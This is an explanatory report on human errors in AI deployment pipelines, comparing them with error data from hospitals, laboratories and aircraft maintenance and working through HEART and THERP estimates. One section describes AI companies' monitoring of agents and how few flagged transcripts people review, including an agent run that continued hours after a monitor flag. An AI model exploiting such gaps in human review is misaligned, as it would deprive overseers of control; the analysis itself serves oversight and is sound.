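# Where human review and handoff errors concentrate in AI deployment pipelines

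## The steps people perform in an AI deployment pipeline, and the ways they go wrong

An AI deployment pipeline is the sequence of steps from preparing a model's training and tests, through its release, to monitoring it in use. Computers do most of the work, and AI systems now write much of the software involved, but people still choose settings, read test results, sign approvals, and pass files and responsibility to one another. They make ordinary errors, such as picking the wrong entry from a menu or leaving a warning out of a note to the next shift. Hospitals, airlines and internet companies have recorded such errors for decades, and in some of those records, the errors seem to cluster at a few routine, frequently repeated steps. If the same is true at AI companies, modest changes to a few steps might prevent a good share of their failures.

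### From training environment to incident response

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough about its procedures for a reader to follow one model through the whole pipeline. Written procedures are a poor guide to how often staff perform each step or get it wrong, and other companies may divide the work differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the pipeline into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with incident response alongside, but a finer division shows the human steps more clearly.

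The pipeline starts with training environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts these tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A person, or an AI system under a person's direction, picks the task, writes the scoring rule and decides which tools and network addresses the model can reach. A faulty scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, and a faulty network setting lets the model act on systems outside the exercise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes running models in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. An engineer whose task needs internet access presumably has to add an exception and later remove it.

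Staff also watch how often automatic checks flag misbehaviour during a run and, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, use those flags to help decide whether to continue or modify it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration. Even a partial safety case would add a document for one person to write and another to check.

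The next step is configuring tests, though this overlaps with training. When staff find a way in which a model fails, OpenAI often turns it into a fixed set of tasks with defined scoring criteria and tracks the results across later models. Someone has to select the model version, the tools it may use and the safeguards that should be on. Testing the wrong version still produces a plausible score, so the error may not be visible in the output. For some of the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, OpenAI also sets in advance the performance level that would suggest a model has reached a more dangerous tier.

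Judging test results takes more thought than running the tests. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish that the model has it. OpenAI therefore weighs scores alongside outside experts' opinions and the findings of red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults. Reviewers must also ask whether the results carry over to real use, because models sometimes recognise a test. In one OpenAI study, models prone to reasoning about the test itself heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect.

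Then somebody approves the release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that reasoning. Somebody has to remember those conditions months later and notice when one occurs.

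Publishing is probably the most clerical stage. A person assembles the software package, checks which files belong in it, sets who can see it and switches on the right safeguards for the right customers. They do much of this through a configuration file or a command they have used dozens of times. OpenAI lists approval by several people among its protections for the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of unreleased models, so at least some access changes should need more than one person's approval.

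After release, companies monitor their systems for safety incidents. OpenAI combines automatic detection with human review, and may also learn of possible incidents from employees, customers, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether each report amounts to a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams contain the damage and look for the root cause, and the company then determines whether it must report to the authorities, and by when. The response can be slow even when detection is quick. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an OpenAI case involving an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools. A monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued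 for another two and a half hours.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and broken rules

The psychologist James Reason sorted human errors by how they relate to what the person meant to do, and safety researchers in many industries use his terms. A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention. For example, an engineer means to test the model version about to be deployed but clicks on yesterday's, one line above it in the list. A lapse is a step that someone leaves out because memory or attention failed. For example, an engineer opens a network exception to fix a bug, intending to close it before the training run, and forgets.

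In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan or judgement behind it was wrong. A team might skip the tests of a model's behaviour on the web because the previous model passed them, not realising that the new one uses the web differently. Deliberate rule-breaking, which Reason called violation, is a separate category, and people often do it just to save time. A release manager who needs a second approval at midnight and supplies it with an absent colleague's login has broken a rule, even if the release turns out fine.

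Real events mix these categories. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, note that the operators at Chernobyl both violated safety protocols and misjudged the reactor's stability. The review groups lapses with mistakes as errors of planning, but it makes more sense to count a lapse as a failure to carry out a plan, because nothing was wrong with the plan in the case of the forgotten network exception.

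A bigger difficulty for anyone studying AI incidents is that an error's category depends on what the person intended. If a company discloses that it misconfigured a test, someone may have entered the wrong setting by accident or chosen it deliberately, believing it was correct. An outsider can't tell which without an account of the person's intention.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, drew a related distinction between three levels of performance. Skill-based performance is practised action that needs little conscious attention, like typing the command that starts the nightly tests. Most slips and lapses happen at this level. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule to it. For example, an on-call engineer closes an alert because it has been a false alarm five times this month. The usual error at this level is a mistake, in which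 the person applies a good rule in the wrong situation or a bad rule that has not yet caused trouble. Knowledge-based performance is needed when no stored rule fits. Suppose a model scores far above its predecessors on a hacking test, in a pattern nobody has seen before. The evaluators have to reason from what they understand of the model and the test, and if they go wrong, it will probably be because that understanding was incomplete.

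The idea that errors cluster at routine steps mostly concerns skill-based work and, to a lesser extent, rule-based work. Repetition makes an action automatic. It also creates more opportunities for error, meaning occasions when someone performs a step and could make a given error. A step may therefore have many errors simply because people perform it often.

The cause of an error may lie outside the person who made it. Xiao and colleagues warn that the label "human error" tends to hide the deeper reasons why systems fail. They credit James Reason with the idea of latent conditions, which are weaknesses already in a system that its owners could find and fix before anyone makes an error. One example is a list that shows two model versions under nearly identical names, which makes an engineer more likely to click on the wrong one by mistake.

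### Review and handoff

Reviews and handoffs occur throughout the pipeline. In a review, someone examines work and accepts, rejects or escalates it, as when a programmer reads a colleague's code change or the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model. In a handoff, people, shifts, teams or organisations pass work, information or responsibility to one another. A reviewer may miss an existing error, whereas a handoff can spoil good work because the receiver lacks a fact that the sender had.

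Handoffs between organisations have become a larger part of the pipeline. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to open its internal systems to four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they receive model checkpoints (copies saved at particular moments in training), source code, training and test data and technical documentation, and they can talk to the engineers responsible. Outside testing has involved handoffs for years. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers spent several months before GPT-4o's launch testing snapshots from various stages of its training. In this kind of testing, someone has to track which snapshot showed which fault and whether later training removed it.

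Apollo Research uses the capitalized term "Handoff" differently, to mean the process by which AI companies transfer their research and development to AI agents until no person remains involved. A plainer name is delegation to AI. This delegation determines how many of the steps above still involve a person.

### How much people still do in late 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was already describing how AI development was increasingly being delegated to AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues have compiled later figures from AI companies' own disclosures. As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure volume, and how they relate to research progress is uncertain.

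People are more involved than a reader might infer from the 90% figure. Anthropic also rates its research and development work by how much of it AI does. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February 2026, which means that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. More than 90% of the work is rated either "leads" or "AI collaborates", where AI does large chunks and people still make the decisions and join the pieces together, so roughly two-thirds is in the "collaborates" category. Anthropic also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so people are presumably making many small decisions under some pressure to hurry.

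Safety review of what the agents do is very different. OpenAI's disclosures imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories (the records of what an agent did on a task) received further review. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about 0.0001%.

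The Anthropic percentage is Apollo's estimate, and it covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It counts dedicated safety review, not engineers reading their own agents' output before using it. Apollo also has a position in the debate, since it wrote the report to argue for a government transparency standard and is one of OpenAI's four evaluators. But the weekly counts come from Anthropic, and even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, people would still review very little compared with what the automatic filters process. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how reliably those human reviewers catch problems.

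Senior staff and safety committees still decide whether to release a model, and people still set the broad direction of research. As of late 2026, human work in the pipeline consists of these rare, major decisions, a small amount of safety review, and many small setup, correction and approval tasks, which no company seems to have counted.

### The argument in four premises

The case for concentrating on routine steps rests on four claims:

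1. In other industries, errors cluster at a few routine, frequent steps.
2. The steps people perform in AI pipelines share the features responsible for that clustering.
3. Disclosed AI failures fit the same pattern.
4. Changing those steps is the best use of the effort available for preventing failures.

The claim about other industries is about where errors occur, which the best-known statistics on human error do not show. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that human failure causes between 50% and 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but these estimates could be accurate even if errors were spread evenly across all tasks. Support for the first premise has to come from studies that sort errors by step, preferably ones that also record how often people performed each step.

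AI pipelines plausibly resemble other workplaces, because starting a test run or publishing a package involves repetition, divided attention and options that look alike, conditions in which people commonly slip. But the resemblance may not last as agents take over setup. People then have fewer chances to slip there, and a larger share of human error may move to reviewing and approving what agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect to run the whole process without people in 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is even roughly right, the second premise describes a situation that is already changing.

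The third premise would give the most direct support because it concerns AI companies themselves. But it depends on what they choose to disclose, and a wrong setting is easier to identify and admit to than a bad judgement by senior management.

The last premise does not follow from the other three, which cover only how often and where errors happen. The best use of effort also depends on how much harm each error does and what it costs to prevent. A company might trace most of its errors to routine set-up and fix them all, yet still have spent its money badly if its worst failure came from a single wrong decision to release a model.

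## Error counts, error rates and opportunities for error

Suppose an AI company's engineers made 30 errors last year while changing settings and three while judging test results. To compare how well they do the two tasks, a reader needs to know how often they did each one. The totals also do not show how many of the errors anyone caught, or how much damage the others did.

Someone who says that errors concentrate at a step could therefore mean any of four things:

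- the step has the most errors;
- it has the highest error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error;
- it has the most uncaught errors;
- its errors do the most harm in total.

A formula connects these quantities:

uncaught errors = opportunities × error rate × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of errors that a reviewer fails to catch. The reviewer may be the person who made the error. The expected loss at a step is the number of uncaught errors multiplied by the average harm each one does. If work passes through several checks, the miss rate has to cover all of them together. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will let through one in a hundred only if they fail independently, and often they do not.

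### A worked example

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) offers some plausible error rates. Jerry Williams, a British human-factors specialist, proposed it in 1985 to help risk analysts estimate how often people fail at a task. He gave each of several broad types of task a starting error probability, such as 0.003 for changing the state of a system by following a procedure and 0.16 for a complex task requiring a high level of understanding and skill.

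In a year, a hypothetical company's staff make 10,000 procedural changes, such as altering the network settings for a training run, and 20 complex judgements, such as whether a model's test results point to a dangerous capability. At HEART's starting rates, they would make 30 procedural errors and 3.2 errors of judgement. Procedural changes would account for about 90% of the errors, even though their error rate is about fifty times lower.

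In studies of self-checking, participants noticed on average 86% of their errors in routine actions and 70% of their errors in unfamiliar problems. If those averages hold here and nobody else checks the work, the miss rates are 14% and 30%.

| | Procedural changes | Complex judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 10,000 | 20 |
| Error rate | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| Errors | 30 | 3.2 |
| Miss rate | 0.14 | 0.30 |
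| Uncaught errors | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| Expected loss if every uncaught error does 1 unit of harm | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| Expected loss if an uncaught error of judgement does 10 units | 4.2 | 9.6 |

If every uncaught error does the same harm, the procedural changes account for 81% of the loss. The two steps cause equal losses when an error of judgement does about 4.4 times as much harm as a procedural one. At 100 times the harm, the 20 judgements account for 96% of the loss. Without any checking, the losses would be equal at 9.4 times the harm.

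Harder judgements do not always have higher stakes. A wrong network setting could let a model act on systems outside its exercise, while misreading a test might only delay a release. Average harm is also hard to estimate if a few disasters make up most of it, because a company may go years without one.

The best place to intervene depends partly on how a remedy's cost grows with use. A colleague who checked everything would review 333 procedural changes for each error present, compared with about six judgements. Manual review therefore makes more sense for judgements, unless procedural errors do far more harm. Redesigning a settings menu costs roughly the same whether staff use it 20 or 10,000 times a year, so it is most worthwhile where there are many errors.

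Delegating work to AI would also change the totals. If agents took over 9,000 of the 10,000 procedural changes, people would make three procedural errors a year, about as many as their errors of judgement, without having become better at either task. The agents' own errors would need a separate count.

An error rate also depends on what the analyst counts as one opportunity for error. When an engineer fills in a configuration file with 40 settings, the analyst could count one opportunity or 40. If each setting has an error probability of 0.003 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the file is about 11%. That is not far below the 16% for a complex judgement, even though each setting is easy to get right.

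### Errors by level of performance

James Reason, whose terms for slips, lapses and mistakes appear above, sorted the errors from several studies into Rasmussen's three levels of performance. *Human Error Types* (2024), an article in the online aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, reports that 61% of the errors were skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based. On a simple count, most errors happen in practised, routine actions.

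Dividing error counts by opportunities for error changes how the types of error rank. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason notes that skill-based errors may be numerous but occur in a small proportion of the opportunities for them, while knowledge-based errors are few but occur in a large proportion of theirs. According to SKYbrary, the ranking reverses completely, because people perform vastly more skill-based tasks than rule-based ones, and vastly more rule-based than knowledge-based ones.

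SKYbrary doesn't report how many tasks of each type people performed, so the reversal is an inference, though a fairly safe one for the two extremes. Skill-based errors outnumber knowledge-based errors by about 5.5 to one, so knowledge-based tasks have the higher error rate if people perform more than about 5.5 skill-based tasks for each knowledge-based one. An engineer who types commands all day and meets one truly new problem a week easily exceeds that ratio.

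*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes two laboratory experiments from the 1980s in which researchers counted errors. In the first, Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Slips in carrying out a step made up 62% of their errors, and wrong choices of method made up 21%. The participants caught 87% of the slips but only 52% of the wrong methods.

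In the second experiment, Rizzo and colleagues gave 16 people a series of tasks on a computer database. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them. In one version, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of their knowledge-based mistakes. In the other, the figures were nearly the same, at 16% and 18%. People may notice slips more easily in general, but the size of the advantage seems to depend heavily on the task. Alexander notes that most laboratory tasks of this kind also let participants work at their own pace with few competing demands, unlike work in a cockpit or, presumably, work just before a model's release.

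People do not always correct the errors they notice. SKYbrary estimates that people both notice and correct about 70% of their skill-based errors, 50% of their rule-based errors and 25% of their knowledge-based errors. Applying those rates to the worked example would leave nine procedural errors and 2.4 errors of judgement. Errors of judgement would then cause the greater expected loss if each did more than 3.75 times as much harm as a procedural error. If HEART's starting probabilities already allow for some self-checking, this calculation counts some corrections twice.

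How well people detect slips also affects which errors end up in incident records. Alexander classified the errors in reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of aviation incidents. Most were lapses or mistakes, and relatively few were slips. She concludes that pilots usually notice and correct a slip before it creates a situation worth reporting. If she is right, incident reports are closer to a count of uncaught errors than of all errors, and the small number of slips in them does not show that slips are rare.

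Lapses appeared often in the reports, and in most cases an air traffic controller had to intervene. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, compared Australian and US accidents and found that skill-based errors were the most common kind of unsafe act by aircrew in both countries. Alexander's results are compatible with this finding, since lapses are skill-based errors too.

Some reporting systems miss almost every error. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer watched nine nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors. The nurses noticed none of them. Scaled up to a full year, the observations implied about 51,000 errors, but staff had filed only 36 reports. An extrapolation from nine nurses is rough, but even if it were ten times too high, staff would have reported fewer than one error in a hundred.

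### How HEART and THERP estimate error probabilities

Good data on human error are scarce, as Xiao and colleagues note, so analysts in industries such as nuclear power often have to estimate error rates. They call this human reliability analysis, and the results go into larger calculations of how likely an accident is.

An analyst using HEART first matches the task to one of nine generic types, which sets the starting probability. The analyst then chooses the conditions that apply from a list of 38 that make errors more likely. Each condition has a multiplier, which is the most by which it could raise the probability. Finally, the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum effect is present, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

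error probability = starting probability × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

M is the multiplier for each condition, and P is the proportion of its effect that applies. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives a multiplier of about 17 for being unfamiliar with a task, about 11 for time pressure and about 1.4 for boredom.

Suppose the staff in the worked example make their procedural changes before a launch deadline, and an analyst judges the time pressure to be 40% of the maximum. The term in brackets is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, which equals 5. The error probability rises from 0.003 to 0.015, and the 10,000 changes produce 150 errors instead of 30. At full time pressure, they would produce 330.

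The same 40% would raise the probability for a complex judgement from 0.16 to 0.8. Full time pressure would give 1.76, which is impossible, so the analyst has to cap the result at 1. The multipliers work tolerably for tasks people rarely get wrong, but they can't apply in full to tasks people often fail.

The evidence for the multipliers is uneven. Williams was assessing his own method when he and Bell looked through some 25,000 papers and other sources. Only 180 met their criteria, which included usable data on errors and at least ten participants per condition. They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their multipliers were still fit for purpose, including some for which they found no new evidence. They found one new study on the effect of having more people on a team than the task needs, in which learner drivers failed their tests more often when another learner was present.

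Their review led them to add two conditions that seem relevant to AI companies. Distraction or interruption can make errors up to four times more likely, a smaller effect than they had expected. People are also about 2.4 times more likely to make an error around 3 a.m. than around 4 p.m., which is a reason to avoid releasing a model in the middle of the night.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is older and more detailed. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, where he and his colleagues had collected data on human performance in nuclear weapons assembly. In 1983, Sandia published the full method for nuclear power plants in Swain and H. E. Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. They also intended the handbook to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and working practices that make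 errors likely.

A THERP analyst divides a task into small steps and draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. The analyst looks up the probability of each failure in the handbook's tables, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for the chance that someone will notice the error and correct it. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that sequence, and adds the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure to get the error probability for the whole task.

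For example, an engineer might have a 0.003 probability of selecting the wrong model version, and a colleague might have a 0.1 probability of missing the error. If the two failures are independent, the probability that the company releases the wrong version is 0.0003. THERP has separate equations for cases where one failure makes the next more likely.

### Tests against simulator data

Nuclear control-room simulators have provided some of the best tests of these methods. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2014, compared the predictions of 13 teams of analysts with the performance of 14 licensed crews at a simulator in Halden, Norway. The crews dealt with ruptured steam-generator tubes and with losses of the water supply to the steam generators, each in an easier and a harder version. The analysts had detailed descriptions of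 the scenarios, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the analysts' predictions.

The teams' error probabilities for the same action differed by a factor of about 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and about 10 in the water-supply scenarios, even after excluding the highest and lowest estimate for each action. No method was consistently more pessimistic than the others, so a cautious analyst could not just choose the most pessimistic one. Many estimates for the hardest actions were also too low. One team estimated a 2.5% chance of failure for an action that every crew failed.

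The predictions were better at ranking actions by difficulty. The teams' combined predictions put the four hardest actions in the tube-rupture scenarios in the right order, although individual teams often ranked actions wrongly. Such predictions may therefore be useful to a company that only wants to know which steps to fix first, provided that it consults more than one analyst.

The team that used HEART ranked the tube-rupture actions about as well as any other team but did less well on the water-supply scenarios, and the NRC rated the team's numerical predictions as fair overall. HEART gives analysts little guidance on choosing the proportions, so two people could reasonably enter 0.2 and 0.6 for the same condition. The team also repeatedly assigned actions to one generic type, changing a system's state by following a procedure, even though it was not a clear match. The worked example uses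 the same type, with its starting probability of 0.003, and the type's fit to an AI company's settings is no better established.

The Halden study could not separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts who applied them. Forester, Liao and colleagues therefore had more than one team apply each method to scenarios in an American plant's simulator (*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, 2016). Their overall findings agreed closely with those from Halden. By comparing teams that used the same method, they also identified parts of the methods that analysts apply differently, which can lead to different results. Choosing a single standard method would not be enough to make analysts agree.

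The crews' results also show how much an error rate can vary within a single step. All 14 crews identified and isolated the ruptured steam generator in the easier scenario. When some radiation readings failed, seven crews did not manage it, even though the task and the definition of success were the same. An average error rate for "isolating the generator" would describe neither situation well. Similarly, a company might find that most errors at a step occur under a particular condition, such as a broken dashboard or an unusually urgent release.

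Simulators are less useful for checking very low error rates. The NRC calculated that if 14 crews perform an action and none fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. At a true rate of 0.003, researchers would need about a thousand attempts to expect even three failures. The simulator data are therefore little help in judging whether Williams's starting probability for procedural changes is right.

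If that probability is too high by a factor of ten, the comparison of counts in the worked example reverses. At 0.0003, the staff would make three procedural errors a year, slightly fewer than their 3.2 errors of judgement. The comparison of rates is more robust, because the procedural rate would have to be more than 50 times higher to exceed the rate for complex judgements.

An AI company could reduce this uncertainty by counting its own errors and opportunities for error. Its software probably logs most configuration changes and releases already, so the opportunities should be easy to count. Errors that people correct within seconds are harder to find, because the only trace may be a command that someone typed twice.

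## Where errors fall in hospitals, aircraft maintenance and internet services

AI companies do not seem to have published error counts for each step of their pipelines, so the evidence on where errors concentrate comes from other industries. Most of it consists of error counts, and few researchers recorded how often people performed each step, which limits what the counts can show about error rates.

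### Medication errors

A drug in a hospital usually passes through four stages: a doctor orders it, someone copies the order onto the ward's medication sheet, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) traced errors through these stages on 11 units of two Boston teaching hospitals over six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about errors and read every patient's record. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists then interviewed colleagues from their own profession about what had happened, and promised that nobody would be disciplined for their answers.

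The researchers included only errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. They found 334 errors behind 264 events.

| Stage | Errors | Intercepted | Not intercepted | Caused an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 (39%) | 63 | 67 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 (12%) | 13 | 27 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 (11%) | 13 | 25 | 4 |
| Administration | 126 (38%) | 2 | 124 | 40 |

Errors were concentrated in ordering and administration, which together accounted for 77% of them. Administration accounted for 51% of the errors that nobody intercepted. Nurses made 86% of interceptions, mostly by catching other people's errors, but when a nurse gives a patient a drug, there is usually no colleague in place to catch a mistake. About 61% of uncaught ordering errors injured someone, compared with 32% of uncaught administration errors, and the two stages caused almost the same number of injuries.

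These counts include failures to catch errors as well as the original errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the researchers counted an error in ordering, dispensing and administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse each had a chance to stop it. Some of the 126 administration errors are therefore failures to catch someone else's error, but the table doesn't show how many.

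Most of the errors were not slips, either. Leape and colleagues attributed 36% of errors at the ordering stage to not knowing enough about the drug, 24% to not knowing something about the patient, such as that their kidneys had failed, and only 11% to slips and memory lapses. Slips and lapses accounted for 73% of errors in transcription, the most clerical stage, but transcription errors caused only two injuries. Doctors order drugs all day, yet their ordering errors usually came from gaps in what they knew, so evidence that errors cluster at frequent steps does not by itself show that they are slips.

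The patients received about 700,000 doses, so there were roughly five serious errors per 10,000 doses. Leape and colleagues did not estimate the number of opportunities for error at each stage, and one order can cover many doses. If an order covered ten doses on average, the error rate per order would have been about ten times the rate per dose administered.

A broader definition of error may reverse that ranking. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, a review of later research, gives estimates of errors in about 7% of prescriptions and 19.1% of opportunities to give a drug. The second figure is about a thousand times the Boston figure for administration, presumably because it includes many errors that could not have hurt anyone. So it is unclear which stage has the higher error rate.

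Later studies reproduce parts of the Boston pattern. In *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events*, a study of 233 hospitalised children in Ethiopia in 2014, ordering accounted for 46% of errors and administration for 35%. Ordering had the most errors in Boston too, but staff there intercepted 48% of ordering errors, compared with 8.5% in Ethiopia, where later checks were apparently much weaker. In Ethiopia, unlike in Boston, ordering therefore also had the most uncaught errors (215, compared with at most 179 at administration).

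The pattern differs more in *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study of 398 errors. It places 39% at the monitoring stage, when staff should check how a patient is responding to a drug, and 34% at ordering. Leape and colleagues had no monitoring stage and treated inadequate monitoring as a cause of errors at other stages, so the choice of categories explains part of the difference. The type of ward probably explains some of the rest.

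### Laboratory tests

The figures for laboratory tests are more lopsided. Specialists divide a test into three phases, which are preanalytical (ordering the test, taking and labelling the sample, and preparing it), analytical (measuring it) and postanalytical (reporting and interpreting the result). In *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, Plebani and Carraro (1997) found that 68% of errors in an Italian hospital laboratory that handles urgent tests were preanalytical, 13% were analytical and 19% were postanalytical.

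Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007), a critique of how researchers count laboratory errors, describes a repeat of the study ten years later. Doctors and nurses in four departments spent three months looking for suspicious results. They questioned 393 of 51,746 analyses, and 160 were errors. About 60% of the errors were preanalytical, 15% analytical and 25% postanalytical. All of the postanalytical errors came from a single problem with the laboratory's information system, so a quarter of the count may represent one fault. The overall rate had fallen from 4,700 to 3,092 errors per million analyses.

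This method finds only errors that make a clinician suspicious. As Westgard points out, it might miss a mismatch between an order and a sample tube if laboratory staff noticed it themselves, while a study based on the laboratory's own records would probably include it.

Errors were even more concentrated in a much larger count. Lin, in *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors*, counted 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results at an American hospital laboratory between January 2022 and May 2023. The count drew on technologists' interventions, incident reports and automated reports, and 98.4% of the errors were preanalytical. Haemolysis, in which red blood cells burst and spoil the sample, made up 70% of the total. Without it, the preanalytical share was still 94.6%. These percentages probably overstate the difference between the phases, because laboratory equipment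 can check every sample for haemolysis but cannot detect that a doctor has misread a report.

Researchers at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia, did count opportunities for error. *Performance Analysis of Clinical Chemistry Laboratory Using Sigma Metrics* reports errors in 9.3% of their 390,836 checks. Of those errors, 76% were in the preanalytical phase, 2% in the analytical phase and 22% in the postanalytical phase. The researchers also scored each phase on the sigma scale, where a lower score means more errors per opportunity. The preanalytical phase scored 2.8, the postanalytical phase 2.9 and the analytical phase 3.5, so the phase with the most errors in this laboratory also had the highest error rate.

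However, many of the errors in Dessie were blank boxes on request forms. *Assessment of Clinical Hematology Laboratory Performance Using Sigma Metrics*, which covers the same hospital's blood-count laboratory, reports that all 12,402 forms lacked the patient's clinical history. This omission seems to account for 22% of the laboratory's errors. It probably reflects a badly designed form or a rule nobody follows, and counting each blank as a separate error makes the preanalytical phase look worse than it is.

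The preanalytical phase also has more steps than the other two. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* (van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) classified 327 incident reports that staff at a Dutch university hospital had filed voluntarily, and placed 77% of the errors in the preanalytical phase. But the study also divided the testing process into 36 steps, and 25 of those, or 69%, are preanalytical, so errors are only slightly more common in that phase than they would be if they were spread evenly across the steps. The most common categories, including wrong orders and lost samples, each account for less than 9% of the reports. Other researchers might divide the process differently, but a phase with many steps will tend to have many errors.

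Most laboratory errors now occur in the preanalytical phase. In the 1980s most were analytical, according to van Moll and colleagues, but automation, standardised tests and better quality control have since made the measurements more reliable.

Preanalytical errors were the most common in the Dutch reports but the least likely to have serious consequences. Ten of the 252 preanalytical errors (4%) had major or disastrous consequences for the patient, compared with eight of the 44 analytical errors (18%) and seven of the 26 postanalytical errors (27%). The analytical and postanalytical phases produced 21% of the errors but 15 of the 25 severe outcomes, including all four disastrous ones. The numbers are small, but van Moll and colleagues also cite a Canadian analysis of 12,278 reports in which postanalytical errors carried the highest risk of severe harm.

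Their explanation is that a preanalytical error often stops or delays the test, while a wrong result can lead a doctor to start the wrong treatment before anyone notices. This explanation depends more on how visible an error is than on how much judgement the step requires. Technical faults caused 27 of the 44 analytical errors.

Westgard suggests that analytical errors may be the most important cause of inappropriate care, because 24 of the 46 errors that led to it in the second Italian study were analytical. That figure is a little suspicious, because the study had only about 24 analytical errors (15% of 160), so all of them would have to have led to inappropriate care. The 46 may also include errors that only led to unnecessary tests. In the first study, Plebani and Carraro linked 19% of mistakes to further inappropriate investigations but only 6.4% to inappropriate care or changes in treatment.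 Westgard is also president of a company that provides quality-control tools to laboratories.

### Errors in diagnosis

Diagnosis is the main counterexample to the idea that the errors most worth preventing occur at routine steps. Only one of the 327 Dutch reports involved a clinician misinterpreting a test result, but van Moll and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims in which misinterpreted results caused 37% of outpatient diagnostic errors.

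Incident reports and malpractice claims have opposite biases. Hospital staff may rarely file an incident report about a doctor's reasoning, and laboratory workers filed about a third of the Dutch reports. A malpractice claim normally requires a harmed patient and a person or institution to blame. Claims are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors misread results, but a better one to which errors have serious consequences.

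*Medical Errors* (Plebani and Piva, 2011) cites similar figures for an earlier decision, whether to order a test. Failure to order an appropriate test accounted for 55% of the breakdowns behind missed and delayed diagnoses in outpatient care, and 58% of the errors in emergency departments. These figures, too, come at least partly from malpractice claims. Choosing a test is usually a matter of judgement, but some of the doctors may have chosen the right test and then forgotten to order it, which would be a lapse.

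It is less clear how much serious harm in hospitals comes from diagnosis. Van Moll and colleagues cite Dutch data in which diagnostic errors made up 11% of adverse events among patients who died in hospital. In another Dutch dataset, 40% of the severe incidents that hospitals reported to the national inspectorate involved errors in the diagnostic process.

These studies suggest that errors of judgement cause a large share of serious harm but rarely appear in a hospital's ordinary incident reports. As in the worked example above, a few very harmful errors of judgement can cause more total harm than many minor procedural ones. The studies can't establish that diagnosis has a high error rate, because none of them shows how many diagnoses doctors made.

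### Omissions in aircraft maintenance

James Reason argued that aircraft mechanics are more likely to leave something out when they reassemble equipment than when they dismantle it. For example, eight different nuts on a bolt can come off in only one order, because each blocks the next. They can go back on in 40,320 orders, only one of which is right, and a missing part may be invisible once the cover is on. This may help explain why some routine steps go wrong more often than others.

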